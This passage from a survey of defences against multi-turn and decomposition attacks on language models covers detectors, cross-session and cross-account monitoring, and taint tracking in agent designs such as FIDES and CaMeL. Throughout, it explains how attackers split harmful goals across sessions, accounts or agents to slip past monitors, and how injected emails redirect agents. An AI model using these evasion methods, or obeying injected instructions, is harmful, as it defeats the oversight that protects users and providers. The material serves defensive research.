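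Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a detector that keeps more than a fixed state but less than a full transcript. It stores a summary embedding for each of the latest 24 messages, and a second network compares the summaries and can look up individual words when needed. In a test of 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. When they replaced the second network with a plain average of the summaries, the detector caught 75.6% of attacks, which means that much of the evidence was in how the messages related to one another.

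On the same conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Unlike Claude Opus 4.7, the smaller detector was trained on 98,626 labelled conversations, many of which contained the same kinds of attack as the test.

### Do special detectors beat a guard that reads everything?

Mishra and colleagues, who do not work for a security vendor, obtained results that favour the general approach, but their first test was flawed. They used CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, in which the 750 gradual attacks have three user turns each and the other 1,050 conversations have one. The number of turns alone therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, so the weighted sum's score of 0.9999 is not evidence that it can recognise an attack. The comparison group was also unsuitable because many of the one-turn conversations were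 direct attacks.

When they compared the same 750 attacks with 132 ordinary three-turn chats, the weighted sum fell to 0.083. It now ranked the two groups almost exactly backwards, because drift measures changes of topic, and people in ordinary chats change the topic more than attackers pursuing a goal do.

A larger version of this comparison uses the 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, for a total of 972 conversations. Each has three user turns, and none of the detectors had been trained on them.

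| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, reading the transcript | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, reading the transcript | 0.695 |
| Weighted sum | 0.063 |

Qwen3Guard did best, although it is a general guard model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3-1B did much worse than CRA-Net, even though it had scored 0.996 on the synthetic sessions. The choice of guard model therefore mattered more than the choice between a transcript and a learned state.

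Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.997 calls for some caution because it is mathematically incompatible with another reported figure, a false-positive rate of 100% at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks. One of the two must be wrong. The attacks and ordinary chats are also matched for length but not for subject, so a guard could separate many of them just by noticing a dangerous topic, which would not help with the toxicologist.

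In the test by Albrethsen and colleagues, a larger version of Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of attacks. The different attacks and the alarm threshold may each explain part of this. A guard can rank conversations well but still miss most attacks if its threshold is too high.

CRA-Net had this problem. Despite its AUROC of 0.919, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks with the threshold carried over from the synthetic sessions. A threshold can also be too low. In another test, CRA-Net DA flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues recommend deciding how many false alarms are acceptable and using ordinary traffic to set the threshold accordingly. Developers would also have to repeat this whenever the traffic changes, because a small change in the threshold can have such a large effect.

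### Types of attack absent from training

An attacker may use a method that the detector wasn't trained on. To simulate this, Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net without one type of attack and then tested it on that type. The table shows the AUROC on the reworded benchmark.

| Type left out | Trained on two other types | Trained on four other types |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.161 | 0.339 |
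| Conditioning | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.076 | 0.418 |

CRA-Net detected conditioning attacks without having trained on them, because refusals decline in similar ways across subjects. It did worse than chance on fragmentation and aggregation when it hadn't trained on them, giving these attacks lower scores than harmless sessions. More varied training helped, but not enough. CRA-Net DA did no better on fragmentation, with a result of 0.259 after training on four attack types. Mishra and colleagues therefore present CRA-Net as a detector for attacks like those in its training data, not as a general guardrail.

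Neither Llama Guard 3-1B nor Qwen3Guard was trained on the benchmark, yet both scored at least 0.979 on each of its five types. The synthetic sessions may be easy for any model that receives their text, since GPT-4o-mini separated the first version perfectly. But a guard that receives the text can also use what it learned about dangerous subjects in training, while CRA-Net receives only eight numbers per turn.

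### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is more useful if it comes before the model has given the last piece of a forbidden answer. DeepContext raised the alarm after 4.2 turns on average, compared with 5.0 for Granite Guardian and 5.8 for PromptGuard 2. The larger Qwen3Guard was faster, at 3.1 turns. But these averages cover only the attacks that each detector catches, so a detector that catches only obvious attacks will seem fast.

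Raising the alarm earlier can also produce more false alarms. On the first synthetic benchmark, with sessions of eight turns, CRA-Net raised the alarm with 1.8 turns left on average and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless sessions. CRA-Net DA raised it with 3.7 turns left on average but wrongly flagged 29% of harmless sessions.

For agents, Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. In one simulated run, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68, so only an alarm from message 25 through message 68 is timely.

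By this measure, even good detectors did poorly on decomposition attacks. The monitor that rated the intent of the whole conversation caught 96% of them, but its first alarm fell within the period in only 17% of cases. The best design, which used one model to quote relevant passages from the transcript and another to score the quotations, reached 50%. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. Allowing a margin of four messages raised the rates by 14 to 27 percentage points.

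Whether an early alarm is a mistake depends on what the system does with it. Of 21 early alarms that Pramod and colleagues examined, only one came when the conversation contained nothing harmful. The others often concerned preparatory steps, where the system might reasonably ask the user a question but ending the run would be premature. The monitors also raised alarms even when no harm occurred. In copies of the runs where the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that rated its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs with most of the models tested.

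## What if the attack is spread over several sessions, accounts or agents?

The running total, CRA-Net and DeepContext all reset when a new conversation begins. The attacker in the earlier example, who set off the alarm at the fifth turn, could avoid it by opening a new conversation after the fourth. The attacker would lose nothing, because the earlier answers are already saved elsewhere.

To detect such an attack, a provider has to link the conversations. The simplest way is by user ID. An attacker with several accounts gets around that, so the provider may check whether the accounts share something harder to replace, such as a payment card, a device or an IP address. If those differ too, the provider has to search the content of the conversations for requests that could be parts of one attack, no matter who sent them.

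*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world, and their own software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

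### Adding up what one user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a detector that records what a user has obtained, not what the user seems to want. A user can easily reword a request to sound innocent, but a finished piece of code is harder to disguise. The detector works as follows:

1. Experts list in advance the components that each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords and code that sends emails.
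2. For each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and gives each component a 1 if the session produced it and a 0 if not.
3. Magnet merges the sessions with a logical OR, V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ, so a component counts as obtained if any session produced it.
4. It flags the user when V contains a large enough share of the components of any one attack.

Unlike a running total, this record doesn't grow through repetition. A toxicologist who asks the same kind of question sixteen times still has only one component on record. But entries never expire, so a web developer who builds a login form in March and a password-reset email in June may permanently have much of what a phishing attack requires on record.

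Isak and Dressman also measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a goal. They divided two harmful goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, into pieces and gave the pieces to nine models in three ways. They ran each combination of goal, model and method 20 times, for 1,080 runs in all. A run counted as a success if it produced at least half the items on a checklist.

| How the pieces arrived | Attack success rate |
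|---|---|
| All in one message | 18.7% |
| One after another in one conversation | 26% |
| Each in a new session | 37.4% |

Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the pieces were in separate sessions, which suggests that the models recognised the overall goal when they could read all the pieces together.

Splitting the attack made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The same must be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced too few checklist items for any of its runs to have succeeded, with or without splitting. The effect is therefore an average over models that differ a lot, and Isak and Dressman say they had too few runs to rank the models.

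They then compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless ones came from real ChatGPT conversations and from attacks that had failed.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% |

Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and its reported F1 score of 84.0%. All these percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. With that split, the three detectors would have caught 75, 121 and 126 attacks. Nearly all of the improvement thus came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's particular method added only five attacks. Magnet would also have flagged six harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in a thousand is an attacker, it would raise about 48 false alarms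 for each attacker it catches.

Magnet's record was more robust when an attacker flooded the history with repeated messages, but not at every volume. At 25 copies, the recall of the detector with the 20-message limit fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. With 5 to 15 copies, Magnet had no advantage.

Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has broken down in advance, and the test assumed that each attacker keeps to one account.

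### Related requests from different accounts

Brown and colleagues built an attack without that restriction to test defences. A weaker model planned the work and gave stronger agents narrow tasks that didn't reveal the overall goal. On a set of difficult security exercises, the weaker model solved none by itself but up to 40% with the stronger agents' help. An ordinary monitor, which reads one agent's transcript at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

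The defence compares requests from all accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request and adds it to the nearest cluster of similar requests, or starts a new cluster. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. This last step is rare, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

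With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% of attacks and blocked a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, with 1.5% of harmless conversations blocked. The ratio is probably far higher at large providers, and Brown and colleagues report that the system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

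Clustering of this kind relies on the fragments resembling one another, but often they don't, because the pieces of one plan can concern different subjects. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system to group such pieces. They assume the worst case, that the provider has no reliable information about who sent any request.

TwinGate uses two encoders, which are small networks that turn a request into an embedding. The first is an existing network, left unchanged, whose embedding sₜ represents the literal meaning of request t. The second produces an embedding zₜ that is meant to represent the goal behind the request. Its training examples came from a collection of 8,681 malicious goals, each broken into fragments by three different models. For a fragment i, the training minimises

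Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ/τ) ],

where p runs over the set P of other texts with the same goal, j runs over every other request in the training batch, and τ sets how sharply the formula distinguishes near from far. The loss is small when a fragment lies much closer to its partners than to everything else. Harmless requests appear only among the j, so training pushes them away from the malicious fragments but never pulls them towards each other. When the researchers pulled harmless requests together as well, performance collapsed.

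For each new request, TwinGate takes these steps:

1. It compares sₜ with the literal embeddings of all earlier requests. If one is almost identical, TwinGate copies the earlier verdict. This prevents it from blocking a popular harmless question just because many people ask it.
2. Otherwise it compares zₜ with the goal embeddings of all earlier requests, and blocks the new request if the closest match is above a threshold.
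3. It stores both embeddings and the verdict.

The first fragment of a new attack usually passes because the guardrail has nothing to match it against yet. In one test, the guardrail blocked its first fragment at position 2.65 in the sequence on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in more than 76% of attacks whose goals were not in the training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. At a rate of 0.2%, a person who sends 50 harmless requests a day would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. In a live test, attacks succeeded 99% of the time without TwinGate and 9% with it. The success rate with TwinGate rose to 18% when the attacker knew the trained encoder's exact weights.

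The harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, such as programming exercises and everyday chats. Presumably few of them overlapped with what the attackers asked for, so the false-positive rate is weak evidence of how TwinGate would treat the toxicologist.

### The same traffic from one attacker or from strangers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) proves a limit that applies to every monitor of this kind. Suppose a harmful task requires three answers, each harmless alone, and three accounts request one answer each. One attacker may own all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts may belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. The wording, timing and account details can be identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only those details cannot tell the cases apart.

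A monitor can respond only to what the provider observes, so it has to treat the two cases alike. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker succeed, while blocking one may turn away an innocent person. A more capable language model doesn't solve this, because it would receive the same traffic in both cases.

The proof also gives the price of protection. Assume that nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from harmless requests for the same thing, and that the attacker tries only once. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can guarantee is then

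max(0, 1 − B/D).

For a single task, D is the number of harmless requests for the necessary piece that the fewest other people want, and B is the number of harmless requests that the monitor is allowed to block on average. Suppose D is 10 and B is 2. The monitor's best option is to block the piece for everybody one time in five, so the attack still succeeds 80% of the time. To stop the attack every time, the monitor would have to refuse all ten harmless requests too.

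A monitor can block fewer harmless requests if it uses account history. If harmless users ask from long-standing, recognisable accounts and attackers use new ones, the monitor can refuse newcomers. In the researchers' data, this stopped every attack while blocking 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. When everybody used new accounts, stopping every attack meant blocking 17.5% of them. The advantage of account history also shrinks if attackers can try again after a block. With at most 1% of those harmless requests blocked, and only attackers using new accounts, the attack success rate was 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

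Sun and colleagues tested nine defences on 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. To stay within the test's limits, a defence could block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. On the main test set, the best defence within those limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. One defence, which had perfect knowledge of which piece each request would provide, stopped every attack, but only by blocking 22% of the harmless requests.

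TwinGate, one of the nine, blocked nothing within the limits. This is far below its earlier 76%, but the retest put it at a disadvantage because the requests were typically more than a thousand tokens long and the adapted version read only the first 64. After Sun and colleagues fixed this, TwinGate could tell requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic fairly well (AUROC 0.78), but it did no better than guessing at telling requests written for an attack from harmless requests for the same piece (AUROC 0.50). It still blocked nothing within the limits, because nearly all its similarity scores were at the maximum, which left no usable threshold.

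TwinGate's results are therefore consistent with the argument, and the formula explains why. If hardly anyone else asks for a fragment, D is close to zero, and a monitor can block the fragment while refusing almost no harmless requests, even without knowing who is combining the answers. TwinGate's original test was probably close to this situation. The retest was at the other extreme. It supplied many harmless requests for every fragment and rotated the attacker's role among them, so no monitor could have picked out the attacker. The retest is a fair illustration of the proof, but neither study measured how often real traffic looks like that.

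The two studies also differ on retries. In TwinGate's own test, extra attempts gave attackers no meaningful advantage, because the system stores failed attempts and later fragments match them. But a harmless user who later asks about the same subject would also be more likely to match those stored attempts.

A false positive rate averaged over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, harmless requests for the relevant pieces made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. The defence with perfect knowledge could have stopped every attack by blocking 0.0155% of all harmless requests, but this is about a quarter of the requests from people who had a legitimate reason to ask for those pieces. Providers should therefore report false positives separately for such people.

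To do better, a provider needs to do more than analyze traffic. It can verify identities, make new accounts expensive or limit retries. It can also restrict how users use an answer, for instance by running generated code only in a sandbox.

### Teams of agents

A developer who runs several agents together can more easily detect a spread-out attack than a provider facing anonymous accounts, because the messages between the agents pass through the developer's own software. But a check on one agent can still miss an attack that involves several. Suppose one agent searches the mailbox for Project X and another sends the summary. The attacker's sentence enters through the first agent, but the second takes the harmful action, and it may receive only an ordinary-looking instruction from the first.

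*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) combines checks on each agent with rules for the whole team. For each agent, language models look for injections in user messages and tool results, and check whether the user's request supports any action that could change something. To set the team's rules, the developer writes each agent a charter that states its role, permitted capabilities and the kinds of message it may send or receive. A central configuration, called the control plane, lists which agents may contact which others.

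Ordinary code checks the routes and message formats, and a language model judges whether a message's content fits the charters. Each check has four possible outcomes: allow the event, give the agent feedback, ask the user or block the event. If checks disagree, the strictest outcome applies. In the Project X example, the sending agent's charter could forbid messages to any recipient the user has not authorised.

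Across six benchmarks, MAS-Guard cut the attack success rate from 27.1–30.9%, depending on the agents' model, to 4.2–8.8%. Utility fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also tested MAS-Guard's parts separately for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Checks in use | All six benchmarks | ACIArena (attacks spreading between agents) | ASB (attacks on one agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 24.0% | 44.6% |
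| Local checks | 7.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| Content of messages between agents | 21.7% | 12.0% | 36.6% |
| Full system | 4.8% | 11.0% | 13.2% |

In the overall figures, the local checks seem to provide nearly all the protection, but 54% of the test attacks came from the two benchmarks that involve only one agent. On ACIArena, the local checks made almost no difference, and the check on messages halved the attack success rate. In an example from another benchmark, an attacker posing as a director turned a quiz task for one student into a request for every student's records. The local checks and the checks on format and capabilities let this through, but the language model blocked it because the request went beyond the agent's role.

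The charters may have been better than a typical developer's, because a coding agent wrote them for each benchmark using that benchmark's documentation and sample cases. Kachuee and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the software connecting the agents. If an outside company runs one of the agents, MAS-Guard can inspect only the messages going in and out, so it could miss a hidden tool call or hostile text in that agent's stored memory, where taint labels would be needed. If a check on the messages between agents exceeds the developer's time limit, the system lets the messages through.

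### What linking costs other people

In the Magnet test, linking a user's sessions raised the share of attacks caught from 45% to more than 70%. Without such links, Anthropic might not have recognised the operation against thirty targets. Linking can also help innocent users, because an earlier session may explain a request that looks odd on its own.

To detect such attacks, the provider has to store and compare records of everyone's conversations, although nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. The TwinGate paper acknowledges that keeping such data indefinitely would violate privacy principles. In its tests, the system worked almost as well when it stored only a quarter as many entries as there were requests. Magnet can keep a list of ones and zeros for each user instead of transcripts, but a record that someone has obtained part of a weapon is also sensitive, especially if it is misleading.

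Linking sessions by content can also identify users who send their requests through a proxy to hide their identity from the provider. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether someone with a user's past conversations could recognise that user's anonymised ones. The method matched at least one anonymised conversation to its user for roughly 50–75% of people in a collection of coding sessions, and for up to about 10% in a collection of general chats. It also wrongly matched 10% of people who were not in the records. That error rate is far too high to justify blocking anyone, but a provider could still use such matches to build profiles.

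This kind of linking probably works better on ordinary users than on careful attackers. Someone who has used a service for a year leaves a long record to compare against, whereas an attacker who opens an account for one short request leaves almost none.

Removing names from the stored conversations does not fully protect people either. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an agent with web access read 30 masked ChatGPT conversations together and identified one person from details that would not have identified anyone on their own. Mishra and colleagues describe the same aggregation problem, but here the details come from the provider's own archive.

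Stricter identity checks would make accounts easier to link, but they would shut out people who cannot or will not identify themselves. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) also warns that reusing an identifier across services lets others combine the records into one profile. It discusses anonymous credentials, which let people prove one fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. A biologist could use one to prove professional status without giving a name. However, such credentials disrupt established workflows, and if they also prevent the provider from linking sessions, Magnet cannot add anything up across them.

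## How does taint tracking follow untrusted input to an action?

Taint tracking records where the values in a tool call came from, which the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode cannot determine. The program around the model marks data from an untrusted source, such as an inbox, and anything derived from that data. Before the agent performs a sensitive action, known as a sink, ordinary code checks whether marked data has influenced that action.

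### Labels in ordinary software

The theory dates from the 1970s, when computer scientists were trying to protect government and military secrets. They had to prevent a user without the right clearance from opening a secret file, and also from reading a copy that another program had saved somewhere less protected. Most access controls checked only who could open which file. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) described how a system could also control where the information went afterwards.

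Denning assigns a security class to every file and variable. The flow relation A → B means that information in class A may move into class B. The combining operation A ⊕ B gives the class of anything computed from data in class A and data in class B. If a program computes c from a and b, the combined class of a and b must be allowed to flow into the class of c.

These rules are consistent only if A ⊕ B is the least upper bound, or join, of A and B. Both classes may flow into their join, and the join may flow into any class that accepts both. A finite set of classes with such joins and a lowest class forms a lattice. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A report that draws on medical and financial records gets the class {medical, financial} and may go only to places where both kinds are allowed.

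Information can also leak without being copied. Suppose b is 1 and a program runs the line "if a = 0, set b to 0". Anyone who reads b afterwards knows whether a was 0, even if the program never changed b. Denning calls this an implicit flow and a direct copy an explicit flow. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an early design for tracking at run time, handled both by tagging the program's current position as well as stored values. Many later systems, including the smartphone tracker TaintDroid, track only explicit flows.

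### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

Developers attach two kinds of label to an agent's data. An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have written or influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Each kind has an order, written x ⊑ y, meaning that data labelled x may go wherever data labelled y is accepted. For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data can go anywhere, while untrusted data can go only where the policy allows it. Similarly, for confidentiality, public ⊑ secret.

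The join works as follows.

| Kind of label | First input | Second input | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Integrity | trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
| Confidentiality, two levels | public | secret | secret |
| Confidentiality, permitted readers | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} | {B, C} |

A join either leaves a label unchanged or makes it more restrictive. When a label is a set of permitted readers, a more restrictive label has fewer readers, so the join is the intersection of the sets.

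Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not allowed to know them yet. The agent reads both emails, so the permitted readers of its reply are the people allowed to read both: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The program therefore does not let the agent send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send him the reply.

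### How FIDES applies labels to an agent

FIDES is an agent design from Microsoft that Costa and colleagues introduced in 2025, in the paper that contains the Project X example. In its simplest form, the labelling works like this:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions enter the conversation as trusted and public.
2. Each tool labels its results. One label can cover a whole result, or each field can have its own, so that the body of an email is untrusted while a timestamp from the mail server is trusted.
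3. The program adds the result to the conversation and updates the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far.
4. The model requests a tool call. The request and all its arguments take on the context label.
5. Before running the tool, a policy engine written in ordinary code compares these labels with the tool's policy. If they violate it, the program blocks the call.
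6. The result of the call gets the join of the labels of the arguments and of any data that the tool read, and the loop continues.

Step 4 is deliberately conservative. In an ordinary program, the tracker can determine from the instruction that c came from a and b. In a language model, any part of the prompt may have affected any part of the output, so FIDES treats the whole output as derived from the whole prompt. Classical taint tracking cannot follow data through the model, a problem that *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tries to solve.

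Two policies cover most cases. Under the trusted-action policy, the agent may take a consequential action only if it decided to do so in a trusted context. Under the permitted-flow policy, the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. For tools that send data out, satisfying either policy can be enough. If the context is trusted, the decision to share came from the user, who may share their own data with anyone. If the context is untrusted, an attacker may have influenced the decision, but the permitted-flow policy limits the recipients to people who already had access to the data.

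A classifier such as PromptGuard 2 estimates how malicious a text looks. FIDES instead labels the attacker's email untrusted because it is an email, and gives a harmless newsletter the same label. An attacker therefore can't avoid the label by rewording the message, and developers have no threshold to set. FIDES can still fail, for instance if a developer labels a source incorrectly, writes too loose a policy, or overlooks a route by which data can travel.

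### The email example, label by label

Suppose the inbox contains one email about Project X from a colleague and one from the attacker. An email's readers are its sender and recipients, and every email body counts as untrusted, as in the tests by Costa and colleagues.

| Event | Context label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary to go to the manager | trusted, readable by anyone | |
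| The model requests a mailbox search | unchanged | allowed, because a search changes nothing |
| The colleague's email enters the context | untrusted, readable by {user, colleague} | |
| The attacker's email enters the context | untrusted, readable by {user} | |
| The model requests an email to the attacker's address | unchanged | blocked |
| The model requests an email to the manager with the summary | unchanged | blocked |

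FIDES blocks the theft without recognising the attack, but it also blocks the summary the user asked to send to the manager. This happens because both requests have the same label, and neither the attacker nor the manager is a permitted reader. The summary would be blocked even without the attacker's message, since the colleague's email is enough to make the context untrusted.

This is over-tainting, and it severely reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, a basic agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four environments, but only 42% with the policies switched on. Once a single untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run also remains untrusted.

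### Hiding the text from the planner

The planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next action, can arrange for an email to be summarised and forwarded without reading it itself. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the developer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any time. An ordinary program called the controller sits between the two models and stores the untrusted text in variables.

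In the Project X example, the run would go like this:

1. The privileged model requests a mailbox search. The controller runs it, stores the emails as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name of the variable.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the emails into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as $VAR2.
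4. The privileged model requests an email to the manager with $VAR2 as its body. The controller fills in the text and sends it.

The attacker's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send email. Willison called his own idea "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

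The full version of FIDES combines this pattern with labels. It hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the context label more restrictive, so the planner can still read trusted fields such as dates. Each part of a tool call can now have its own label.

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Integrity | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to send an email | the planner | trusted | trusted |
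| The manager's address | the company directory | trusted | trusted |
| The body | the quarantined model | untrusted | either |

The call goes ahead, and the manager gets the summary. The planner can read a variable itself, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what the planner can do next.

### What the attacker can still change

The attacker can no longer control which action the agent takes but can still control the content of the summary. They could use the hostile email to instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues note, or to report that the project is finished. A stricter policy could require the body to be trusted as well, but this would block every summary of an email.

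FIDES also lets the agent reply to its user without a check, because it does not count a reply as a consequential action. The phishing campaign analysed by Barracuda targeted such replies. Willison warns that a manipulated summary could also persuade users to paste their own private data into an attacker's website. Labels could help if the application showed the user which parts of a reply came from untrusted sources, but the user would still have to heed them.

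### CaMeL and the flow of data

The Dual LLM pattern has a gap that Willison missed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so it calls the quarantined model to extract the address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

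CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking data as well as isolating the planner. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python. For Project X, it might look like this:

```
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise the progress", emails)
manager = look_up_manager()
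send_email(recipient=manager, body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its source and who may read it. The tags show that `summary` came from `emails` and `manager` came from the directory. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags. In Bob's case, the recipient comes from the notes, so the interpreter can require the user to confirm the address unless it is already on a trusted list. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can then change only the value of a variable, which is what the policies check. *CaMeLoT* describes a successor system that also verifies the plan before it runs.

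Willison (2025) says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the design also benefits privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so it can be a small model on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then never receives the emails.

The privileged model has to write the whole program, including every branch, before any data arrives. It also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that developers had to add these formats to all the tool descriptions in two benchmarks before the agents were reasonably useful. Developers need to do this only once for each set of tools.

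FIDES instead decides step by step, which is more flexible but takes far more computation because the planner rereads the history each time. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested designs based on CaMeL and FIDES with agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL-based design added 1.88 times the undefended agent's total token use, while the FIDES-based design added 29.6 times that total. The two completed a similar share of tasks.

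### Releasing one bit

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner's decision depends on what the emails say, but if it reads them, its context becomes untrusted and it can no longer create the event.

FIDES can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer. The software that generates the model's output allows only "true" or "false", so an attacker can't insert a sentence into the answer. The type of the answer becomes part of its label. Types have an order too, based on how much information they can carry: a true-or-false answer ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text. A policy can then let an untrusted true-or-false answer influence an action but forbid untrusted free text from doing so. If the answer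 is true, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the meeting details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can still produce a false meeting or hide a real one, but can't turn the task into a bank transfer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three bits. This limit applies to each answer separately, so ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases. Each additional query the planner makes about a hostile email therefore gives the attacker more influence.

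Costa and colleagues did not include this feature in their AgentDojo tests, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

### What FIDES and CaMeL achieved

To test FIDES on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because FIDES could open its variables and act on what it read. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either agent. So the policies provide the guarantee, and the variables keep the agent useful enough to run with the policies on.

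AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the checks on. The researchers reviewed such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the policies had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only some text. A user who received a falsified summary might not agree that the attack had failed. The researchers also knew where the attacks would be, so their labels were ideal. The final count of zero shows that the checks work when the data is labeled correctly, but the test didn't measure whether a typical developer would manage that.

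The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present, using GPT-4o.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

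With policies on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner, and 16 points more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. But over-tainting had already severely limited the basic planner in both comparisons. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Under attack, the unprotected agent fell to 72%, while FIDES stayed at about 50%.

With the policies off, hiding text lowered the score by 6.3 points with o1 but by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often used the variables incorrectly or failed to query the quarantined model. The loss depends a good deal on the planner's skill. Both models are from 2024, and a current one would probably lose less, but even a better planner can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

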